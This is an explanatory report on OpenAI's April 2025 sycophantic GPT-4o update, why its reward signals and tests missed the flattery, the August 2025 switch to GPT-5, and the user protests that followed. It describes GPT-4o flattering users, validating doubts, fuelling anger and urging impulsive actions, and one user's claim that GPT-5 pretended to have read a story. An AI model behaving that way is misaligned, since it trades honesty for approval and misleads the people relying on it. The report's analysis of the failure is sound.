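# The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5, and the dispute over warmth and sycophancy in ChatGPT

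## How is ChatGPT's personality set, and how did GPT-4o come to flatter its users?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. It runs on several language models, and most people use the default, which answers when the user hasn't chosen a model. GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the older models from its consumer apps. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the removal a big surprise in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

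Many users found GPT-5 cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It then made later models warmer, and on 13 February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less than GPT-4o did, and it had reason to. An update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI then explained in some detail what had gone wrong, which required describing how it sets a model's personality.

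### What shapes a model's manner

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that stage it has no settled way of treating people. It acquires one mostly in post-training, the training that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May after the April failure, describes two stages of post-training. First, OpenAI trains the model to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people and existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores each answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

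Each of these scores is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines many of them. It wants them to cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like it. These aims can conflict, so the weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. If slightly friendlier answers score slightly higher over many rounds of training, the model becomes friendlier, even if nobody at OpenAI decided that it should.

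OpenAI also repeats the process on models already in service. By the time of its May account, it had given GPT-4o five major updates, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. The name "GPT-4o" therefore covers a series of versions, and people who loved its manner in the summer of 2024 had used a different version from those who loved it in the spring of 2025.

OpenAI can change a model's behaviour faster through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it places ahead of a conversation. A new line can take effect within hours, with no retraining, and deleting the line undoes the change. In January 2026 OpenAI used this method to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. The instructions can counteract tendencies from training but can't remove them. Users can add their own instructions in ChatGPT's settings, and by 2026 they could also pick a base style and adjust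 traits such as warmth and emoji use.

Since GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT has also had a router, which chooses the model that answers each message. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a single auto-switching system. By October 2025, the company was using the router to choose particular models for messages that showed signs of acute distress. A user may therefore notice ChatGPT's manner change during a conversation even though OpenAI hasn't retrained any model. The router played no part in GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, which came from post-training.

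All these tools are supposed to serve the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, but the models do not always follow it. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and says it treats such conflicts as serious bugs.

### Telling warmth from flattery

Warmth is a friendly, caring manner. Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them, through praise, agreement or validation, when the facts or their interests call for something else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a July 2025 paper on the April update, uses a borrowed phrase to describe the extreme case, a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Warmth and sycophancy often occur together, and people in the dispute over GPT-4o have regularly confused them.

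Suppose a user plans to leave her job and put $40,000 of savings into a shop that sells only scented candles. By her figures, she needs ninety sales a day, and about two hundred people walk past the shop daily. She asks ChatGPT to assess the plan. Here are three invented replies.

- Warm and candid: "Wanting a shop of your own is a lovely ambition, and I can see the work you've put into this. The sales figure worries me, though. Nearly every second passer-by would have to buy a candle. Could you run a market stall for a few months before you resign?"
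- Cold and candid: "The plan fails on its own figures. Ninety sales from two hundred passers-by is unrealistic. Keep your job."
- Warm and flattering: "I love this! You have the heart of an entrepreneur, and customers will feel it the moment they walk in. Trust your instincts and go for it."

The warm candid reply and the cold one contain the same judgement, and the user can act on either, though she may well prefer the warm one. If OpenAI changed a model so that it gave the cold reply instead of the warm candid one, that would be a change of tone. The flattering reply has the same tone as the warm candid one but leaves out the only thing the user needed to know. A change from warm candour to warm flattery would therefore be a value change, meaning a change in which aim takes priority when aims conflict. In this case, approval would take priority over candour. A cold reply such as "Sound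 plan. Proceed." would also be sycophantic.

OpenAI had drawn much the same distinction in its own rules two weeks before the bad update. In OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of 11 April, one rule requires empathy, with "warmth and gentleness", and another forbids sycophancy. When a user asks for criticism, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board rather than simply praise the user's ideas. The Model Spec also forbids white lies. If a user has cheated on his girlfriend and wonders whether she will forgive him, the assistant may offer sympathy and ideas for rebuilding trust, but it may not assure him that she will.

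In that document's worked examples, coldness and flattery are separate faults. One user announces, with many exclamation marks, that a law school has accepted her. A reply that congratulates her and then asks whether she is ready for all the work counts as a violation, because it plays down her joy. Another user says he is bad at drawing faces. A cheerful reply that says he is probably better than he thinks is also a violation, because it gives him nothing to work with.

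A third example shows how small the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable reply can be. A user submits a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room, and both replies are full of praise. The main difference is that the acceptable one gently mentions that the poem ignores the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. It also suggests a way to improve the imagery. A person checking for candour would notice that the other reply doesn't mention the syllables, but a score based on how pleasant an answer is to read would be nearly the same for both.

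OpenAI's 2026 essay on the Model Spec states the difference between tone and substance more generally. It treats tone and style as defaults that may shift with context, even if the user has not asked for a change. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that should change only if the user explicitly overrides them, and should not "quietly drift based on vibes". Under that rule, the candle-shop user might get the cold reply because she writes curtly, but she should get the flattering one only if she has said she wants encouragement and no criticism. The April 2025 edition of the Spec was a little less clear on this distinction, since it gave the rule on empathy and the rule against sycophancy the same rank.

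### How the April update came about

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company prepared the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried these on some live users. The version that stood out came to be known inside the company as HH.

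In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tried it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also press thumbs-up for answers that agree with them, as research on human ratings had already shown. OpenAI wrote that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

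What "weakened" means is easiest to see with numbers. OpenAI has published no weights, so the ones below are invented. Suppose that there are only two signals, the primary one and approval, and that the model can answer the candle-shop user in two ways. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let *w* be approval's share of the total weight, so that the primary signal has the share 1 − *w*. The combined rewards are:

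- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer gets a higher reward when 0.5 + 0.4*w* > 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which simplifies to 0.8*w* > 0.3, or *w* > 0.375. Training therefore pushes the model towards flattery once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight.

| Approval's share of the weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
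|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In this example, the two answers and their scores on both signals are the same at 50% as at 20%. The candid answer still scores higher on the primary signal, but that signal counts for less at 50%.

OpenAI said that changes which looked good individually did harm together, and the same numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal has a fixed weight of 1 and three separate changes each add 0.25 of weight on approval. One change brings approval's share to 20% (0.25 out of 1.25) and two bring it to 33% (0.5 out of 1.5), and in both cases the candid answer still scores higher. The third raises the share to 43% (0.75 out of 1.75), and the flattering answer then scores higher. A team that tested each change alone would have found nothing wrong. The real update was more complicated, because fresher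 data and memory are not reward signals, and reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of answers gradually instead of picking one winner.

The threshold also depends on how well the primary signal detects flattery. In the example, the candid answer leads by 0.3 on the primary signal and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the candid answer led by only 0.1 on the primary signal, the threshold would fall to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, and even a modest weight on approval would be enough for the flattering answer to win. So a company in OpenAI's position would need to know how its other signals score flattery before it adds one that rewards approval.

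### Why the tests did not stop it

Before launching the new version, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of messages, to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, and the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of live users while others kept the old one. Its own experts also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check".

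The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance (attachment to or dependence on a chatbot at the expense of the rest of a person's life), but had not made that work part of its launch process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse as a gap in the science. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentioned that an independent developer, Tim Duffy, also had a benchmark available by the time of the rollback.

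The A/B test results were also good. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. The update had just added thumbs data to training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to do, and the good result was weak evidence that its answers had improved. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

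OpenAI's and the Times's accounts of what the experts noticed do not quite agree. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off. The reporters describe it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they remember the order of events correctly, people at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI's statement that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" may still be accurate about the formal testing, but it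 makes the warning sound vaguer than these employees recall.

OpenAI then had to weigh favourable test results against the unease of a few specialists. It chose to launch the update, and has since said that was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in his commentary on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He is probably right, although the decision must have been harder at the time than it looks now. OpenAI itself says that vibe checks involve some judgement and taste, and a company that dropped an update whenever a few staff disliked its tone would release very little. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy; with one, it could have checked the testers' impression in an afternoon or so.

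It is harder to say how much commercial pressure mattered. Under Nick Turley, who was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks this figure because returning users are a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A critic would reply that flattery also brings people back. OpenAI said it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, but it did not specify which signals mattered most.

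### Four days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday the 25th. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and made little effort to explain it. The Decoder, a technology news site, complained that there was once again no official changelog. OpenAI said only that GPT-4o would now handle memories differently, do better in science and engineering, and steer conversations more actively towards "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, and promised a fix.

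Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was showering them with compliments and telling them they were geniuses. One asked, in mockery, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and over-reliance on the chatbot. It added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree the company had not seen a year earlier. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

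Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

OpenAI said that users now had a version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company had restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI kept GG because it also contained gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its release notes for GG, which a user copied into a forum thread, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), OpenAI promised a model that "feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative"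 and used fewer emojis, but did not warn about flattery.

The rollback removed the worst of the problem but not all of it, and hundreds of millions of people went on using the model until August. There had also been signs before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a run of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update made an existing tendency much stronger, and so obvious that users could laugh at it.

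### What OpenAI concluded, and what it promised

OpenAI gave two public explanations within a week. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had skewed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison called this explanation relatively thin. He much preferred the second, the long account of 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem of a computer outage, but for a personality bug.

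The longer account is also the more cautious of the two. In it, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. For example, the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also said that memory made the effect worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of this happening broadly. The inquiry that the Times describes found, more bluntly, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That may well be the main cause. Stronger evidence would come from retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and publishing the effect on sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's two posts reports such a test.

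It is also slightly unclear whether the thumbs signal was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. Yet in its first explanation, OpenAI had said it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models in general. The two posts don't settle this, but perhaps the company had used the data before in a weaker or less direct form, and the April update made it a reward signal in its own right.

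OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. These include hallucination (the confident invention of facts), deception, unreliability and problems with personality. It would do so even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good, as had happened in April. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, let users opt in to early "alpha" tests of some models, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

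Outsiders can check OpenAI's release notes, which did become more informative about tone. They can't as easily check decisions to block a launch, which still depend on someone inside the company judging whether a bad feeling about a model is serious enough. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the April update as a case in which a model violated OpenAI's own specification. It also notes that the company disclosed little about its behaviour evaluations beyond blaming the weighting of feedback. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that compare its models with the Model Spec. This was long after it had launched GPT-5, the first new default model since the promise, and heard from users who wanted GPT-4o back.

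## What happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. Altman opened by saying that about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and predicted that they would love GPT-5 much more than any earlier AI. Later in the broadcast, a presenter mentioned that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models", a software term for withdrawing them.

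According to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine-made transcript of the broadcast, the presenter then asked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write a heartfelt but hopeful eulogy for the earlier ChatGPT models. The aim was to show that GPT-5 wrote better. GPT-4o's eulogy, which the team had generated in advance, said goodbye to "the models that came before" GPT-5, which included GPT-4o itself. The presenter found one of its lines generic. She preferred GPT-5's eulogy, which credited the old models with helping people to pass tests, soften emails and say things they couldn't quite say alone. She found GPT-5's replies more genuine and emotionally resonant. OpenAI does not seem to have expected complaints that the new model was cold.

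### The removal

OpenAI's notice of 7 August, which Willison copied out, listed eight models for retirement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Those whose names begin with "o" are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. A spokesperson confirmed this in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, and said users would no longer have to pick a model for each task.

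Users kept their old conversations, but new replies came from GPT-5 models. Chats begun with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 or either version of o4-mini now opened in GPT-5. Those begun with o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking, the new reasoning model, and those begun with o3-pro opened in GPT-5 Pro.

OpenAI gave no notice before removing GPT-4o, the model most people used, though it had given notice when retiring GPT-4. On 10 April 2025 it announced that GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT on 30 April, 20 days later, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. On 7 August, the day GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for Standard Voice Mode, an older way of speaking with ChatGPT aloud. In September it postponed that retirement because some users were fond of the mode.

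### How the router worked

OpenAI removed the old models partly to get rid of the model menu. Before the launch, Altman told journalists that the list of models was a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Willison pointed out that many people never used the menu, so they stayed on GPT-4o and missed a year of progress in the reasoning models.

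*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools such as web search, and what the user asks for. For example, typing "think hard about this" pushes a message towards the reasoning model. OpenAI said it keeps training the router on live signals, including when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over.

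In the launch demonstration, a presenter asked GPT-5 for a quick refresher on the Bernoulli effect, the link between a fluid's speed and its pressure, and it answered at once. When she then asked for an animation of the effect, GPT-5 reasoned first and wrote nearly 400 lines of code in about two minutes.

Altman called the dividing line between those two requests the decision boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router scores each message for difficulty from 0 to 1 and sends everything above 0.6 to the reasoning model. A request to rephrase an email scores 0.2, a question about tax on a second home 0.55, and a mathematical proof 0.9, so only the proof goes to the reasoning model. If OpenAI lowers the boundary to 0.5, the tax question goes there too, but the user waits longer and OpenAI spends more on computing. The user doesn't see the scores or the boundary, and may notice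 only that ChatGPT handled her tax question badly on Monday and a slightly more complicated one well on Tuesday.

The router, which Altman called the "autoswitcher", broke on launch day. In a post on 8 August, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Altman did not say where the messages went instead, but his remark makes sense if the fast model answered questions that needed the reasoning model. In the example above, the proof would have failed without any effect on the email.

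If that is right, the fault hurt some people much more than others. Users of o4-mini had chosen a reasoning model, and OpenAI had moved their chats to a GPT-5 that reasoned only when the router activated reasoning. People who chatted with GPT-4o about their day had never used a reasoning model, and the fast model would probably have answered most of their messages even if the router had worked. The fault is therefore a good explanation for stupid answers on launch day, but it doesn't explain cold answers well.

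OpenAI repaired the router within a day and adjusted how it chose between models so that users would get the right one more often. But unevenness is hard to eliminate. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies such systems, told Goldman that routing is an intuitive idea but very hard to do well. He suspected, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that subtly contradicted each other. Some users suspected that the router existed to send them to cheaper models. OpenAI's description of the router does not mention cost, but the fast model is cheaper to run, and users had no way to check the motive. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users to the reasoning model automatically and let them select it themselves, "to maximize choice".

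### The Reddit session and the first reversal

Altman and members of the GPT-5 team answered questions on Reddit on Friday 8 August. Bort (2025) reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'bumpy' GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back* that users pressed them to restore GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 worked less well for them. Users also asked about a botched chart in the launch presentation, already widely known as the "chart crime". The loss of GPT-4o was the most persistent theme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman responds to user concerns at a GPT-5 AMA*. Several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

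Altman at first defended GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o in every respect. Then, around noon in San Francisco, he wrote on Reddit, "[O]k, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the older model back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists the livestream's start time as 10 a.m. the previous day, about 26 hours before Altman's promise.

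In his post about the router, Altman repeated the offer and said OpenAI would also double the GPT-5 message limits for Plus users, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to trigger reasoning manually. He conceded that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for".

Altman also admitted that day that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Ticong (2025) reported this in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, along with Altman's plans to make GPT-5 warmer soon and eventually let users adjust its tone. Subscribers could now find GPT-4o by turning on the "show legacy models" setting.

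### From 9 to 14 August

Complaints continued over the weekend, and a petition to keep GPT-4o circulated. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to restore GPT-4o to Sunday 10 August, but Willison had already quoted it on Friday. On Sunday, Altman said that paying users should expect a much higher limit of 3,000 reasoning messages a week. In a separate post on people's attachment to particular models, he said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users relied on in their work.

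On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI undid most of what remained of the original plan. According to its release notes, users could now choose Fast or Thinking themselves, or choose Auto to let the router decide. The limit of 3,000 Thinking messages a week took effect for Plus users, who could use a smaller reasoning model after reaching it. GPT-4o returned to the main menu for all paying users without their having to change a setting, and they could turn on a setting to bring back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 came back only for Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, because it takes so much computing power to run.

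Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew GPT-4o again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told a reporter that not keeping GPT-4o available, at least for a while, "was a miss", and that people's attachment to it had surprised him. Heath (2025) reported in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that OpenAI would warn users before removing any old model.

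On Thursday 14 August, Altman, Turley and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had dinner with a group of journalists in San Francisco. By then, according to Platformer, OpenAI had spent the week reversing many of its first decisions. GPT-5 was still the default, and on Friday OpenAI gave it a warmer manner.

### Who got GPT-4o back

Only people who paid did. The table gives the position of each group on launch day and after the changes of 12 August.

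| Group | On 7 August | After 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | GPT-5 up to a limit, then GPT-5 mini; no older models | No older models and no higher limits |
| Plus | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking; older models removed | GPT-4o in the menu; o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 through a setting |
| Pro | Unlimited GPT-5, plus GPT-5 Pro; older models probably available through a setting | As Plus, and GPT-4.5 |
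| Team | GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro; reports on older models conflict | As Plus |
| Enterprise and education | Older models for about another week | GPT-4o in the menu |
| API developers | Older models still available | No change |

Free users lost GPT-4o but gained a more capable model. Before the launch, they had GPT-4o up to a limit and then GPT-4.1 mini. Now they had GPT-5, including some reasoning, which OpenAI described as the first time its most advanced model had been open to the free tier. But they were limited to ten messages every five hours, according to Android Authority, and could get GPT-4o back in ChatGPT only by subscribing. OpenAI's priorities for its computing power partly explain these restrictions. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reported that Altman put paying ChatGPT users first, existing commitments to API customers second, and improvements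 to the free tier after both.

Reports conflict over whether Pro subscribers lost GPT-4o. OpenAI's notice of 7 August made no exception for them. But BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that Pro, Team and Enterprise users had kept the older models from the start, and a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *GPT-5 is out* understood at launch that Pro users would keep them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can enable a setting to continue accessing legacy models* described a switch that kept o3 and GPT-4o selectable. On 8 August, Altman offered GPT-4o only to Plus users, which would have been odd if Pro subscribers, who paid ten times as much, had also lost it. Pro subscribers probably did keep GPT-4o, though some may never have found the switch needed to use it.

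Large organisations had more warning than individuals because GPT-5 reached them later. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* told business readers that they had about a week left with the old models. According to a later version of OpenAI's help page *Legacy model access for Business, Enterprise, and Edu users*, these customers can switch older models back on for a limited transition period, which is roughly what individual users had asked for.

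Developers who used GPT-4o through the API still had access to it that week. Willison saw no announced plan to withdraw it from the API, and he thought a small but determined group of ChatGPT users might move to other chat services built on it.

### Why the backlash is weak evidence about warmth

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it changed much more about ChatGPT than its manner, all at once, and people were angry about different things. The backlash therefore doesn't show how the public reacted to a colder ChatGPT alone.

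Losing the choice of models was a separate complaint. Some subscribers had built routines around particular models, using one for code and another for prose, and the launch disrupted those routines. For those who relied on o3 for difficult problems, the complaint had little to do with affection, although Platformer found people who missed o3's personality too.

Plus users could at first send 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking if they selected it by hand, according to PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI's GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users*. Messages that the router sent to the reasoning model did not count toward this limit, but that was little help on the day the router was broken. The same article put the general GPT-5 limit for Plus users at 160 messages every three hours, twice the allowance for earlier models. People who mostly chatted therefore had more room than before, while heavy users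 of reasoning could feel restricted. The weekly limit for GPT-5 Thinking later rose to 3,000 messages.

Users also reported slow replies and mistakes, including a widely shared map of North America on which GPT-5 had mangled the place names. The router fault may explain some of these errors, but people were still posting new mistakes on 10 August, after the repair.

Complaints about short answers and about manner are the most closely related to warmth, and they are hard to separate. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* described users who had told GPT-5 about the death of someone they loved and received recommendations for funeral homes. The older models, by comparison, had been almost too emotional and wordy. A reply without condolences is both shorter and colder, and a user who dislikes it may not know which bothers her. OpenAI had also meant to change the manner,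 describing GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and sparing with emojis, so some people who asked for warmth may have been missing agreement.

In the week before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT would soon help people think through big personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving them an answer. Some users complained that GPT-5 avoided emotional subjects. They may have been reacting to this policy, the new model's training, or both.

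The demand to bring back GPT-4o doesn't show which of these grievances drove it, because GPT-4o was a remedy for nearly all of them. It was familiar, wrote at length, and answered without a router, and its return let users choose a model again. Accounts of why the older models returned also differed. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* attributed their return to the failure of the router, whereas Altman had attributed GPT-4o's return to the passion of the people who missed it.

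It is also unclear from the protests how many people minded. Platformer quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. That is a lot for Reddit, but it is about one upvote for every 70,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. Most of the others never voted on anything, and they may have been content, indifferent or unaware that the model had changed.

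Within five days, OpenAI had fixed the router, raised usage limits, restored the model menu and brought back GPT-4o, so if complaints fell afterwards, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

The choices people made after 12 August are more informative. From then on, Plus subscribers had a working router, generous limits and direct control over reasoning, so those who still chose GPT-4o probably preferred something about the model itself, such as its warmth, flattery, long answers or familiarity. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so this evidence covers only paying subscribers.

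From the first day, OpenAI offered four optional personalities for GPT-5, including Listener, which was "warm and laid-back". This counts against the idea that people wanted only a warm tone. Many users may not have known about Listener, since it was in a settings menu, but those who tried it and still wanted GPT-4o back must have been missing something it didn't provide.

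## What did the protesters say they had lost, and what did they ask for?

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back explained why in public, most visibly on X under the hashtag #keep4o, which gave the Keep4o campaign its name. Three studies have sorted samples of public posts by what the writers said they missed. Two cover the first days of the protest in August 2025, and the third runs to the end of March 2026. Some protesters missed a companion, others missed a tool they worked with, and many objected to having no say in the replacement.

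### The first nine days

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the 1,482 English-language posts, including replies, that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, and nearly four in ten of the replies were to Altman. Lai, of Syracuse University, and a second researcher read every post. They first noted themes freely, then marked each post for ten kinds of attachment or dependence. A post could get more than one mark, and 59% got none.

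In about 27% of the posts, the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion or felt a bond with it, which Lai calls relational attachment. Some users had named their chatbot and did not believe the character could survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another mourned a chatbot called Hugh and was sorry not to have said goodbye. Others credited GPT-4o with getting them through anxiety or depression.

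About 13% of posts expressed "instrumental dependency", which Lai presents as reliance on GPT-4o for work and other tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". But only 3.7% of posts were labelled as being about productivity. Most of the rest of the 13% were labelled "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood, and could as easily have counted as attachment.

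The 27% is also rough. It can't include Lai's most common mark, for posts that treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, because 33% of posts had that mark. On the other hand, Lai writes that a post counted only if both researchers had marked it, but the published shares for the most common marks match the first researcher's alone. The second researcher marked companionship in 16.7% of posts, while the published share is 22.5%.

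The category "personal relevance" doesn't distinguish people who missed warmth from people who missed flattery, because either can make a user feel understood. Some people said they missed GPT-4o's criticism. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, paraphrases a user who relied on GPT-4o for critiques of fiction. The user said GPT-4o had picked up symbolism and irony unprompted, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't.

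Users of the companion app Replika had also reacted with anger and sorrow when it removed a feature for erotic roleplay in 2023. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about that change with posts about the arrival of GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's whole personality had gone. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since people download Replika for companionship and most people presumably use ChatGPT for something else.

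### How much did the loss of choice matter?

One user told OpenAI in August, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared the company to a tyrannical parent who pulls a child's plate away. Lai suspected that such complaints had turned private disappointment into a protest about rights, and used word lists to test this.

One list scored posts from 0 to 3 for how strongly they described a loss of choice. A phrase such as "suddenly changed" scored 1, "no option" scored 2, and "forced" or "dictated" scored 3. Another list covered rights language, such as "democracy", "voice" and "consent", and a third covered grief, betrayal and attachment. An invented post reading "You forced this on us, and users deserve a voice" would score 3 for lost choice and also count as rights language.

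| Wording about choice | Posts | With rights language | With language of grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights language was more than three times as common in the posts with coercive wording as in the large group of posts with little or none, while the language of grief hardly varied. Lai connects this with what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom someone has taken away.

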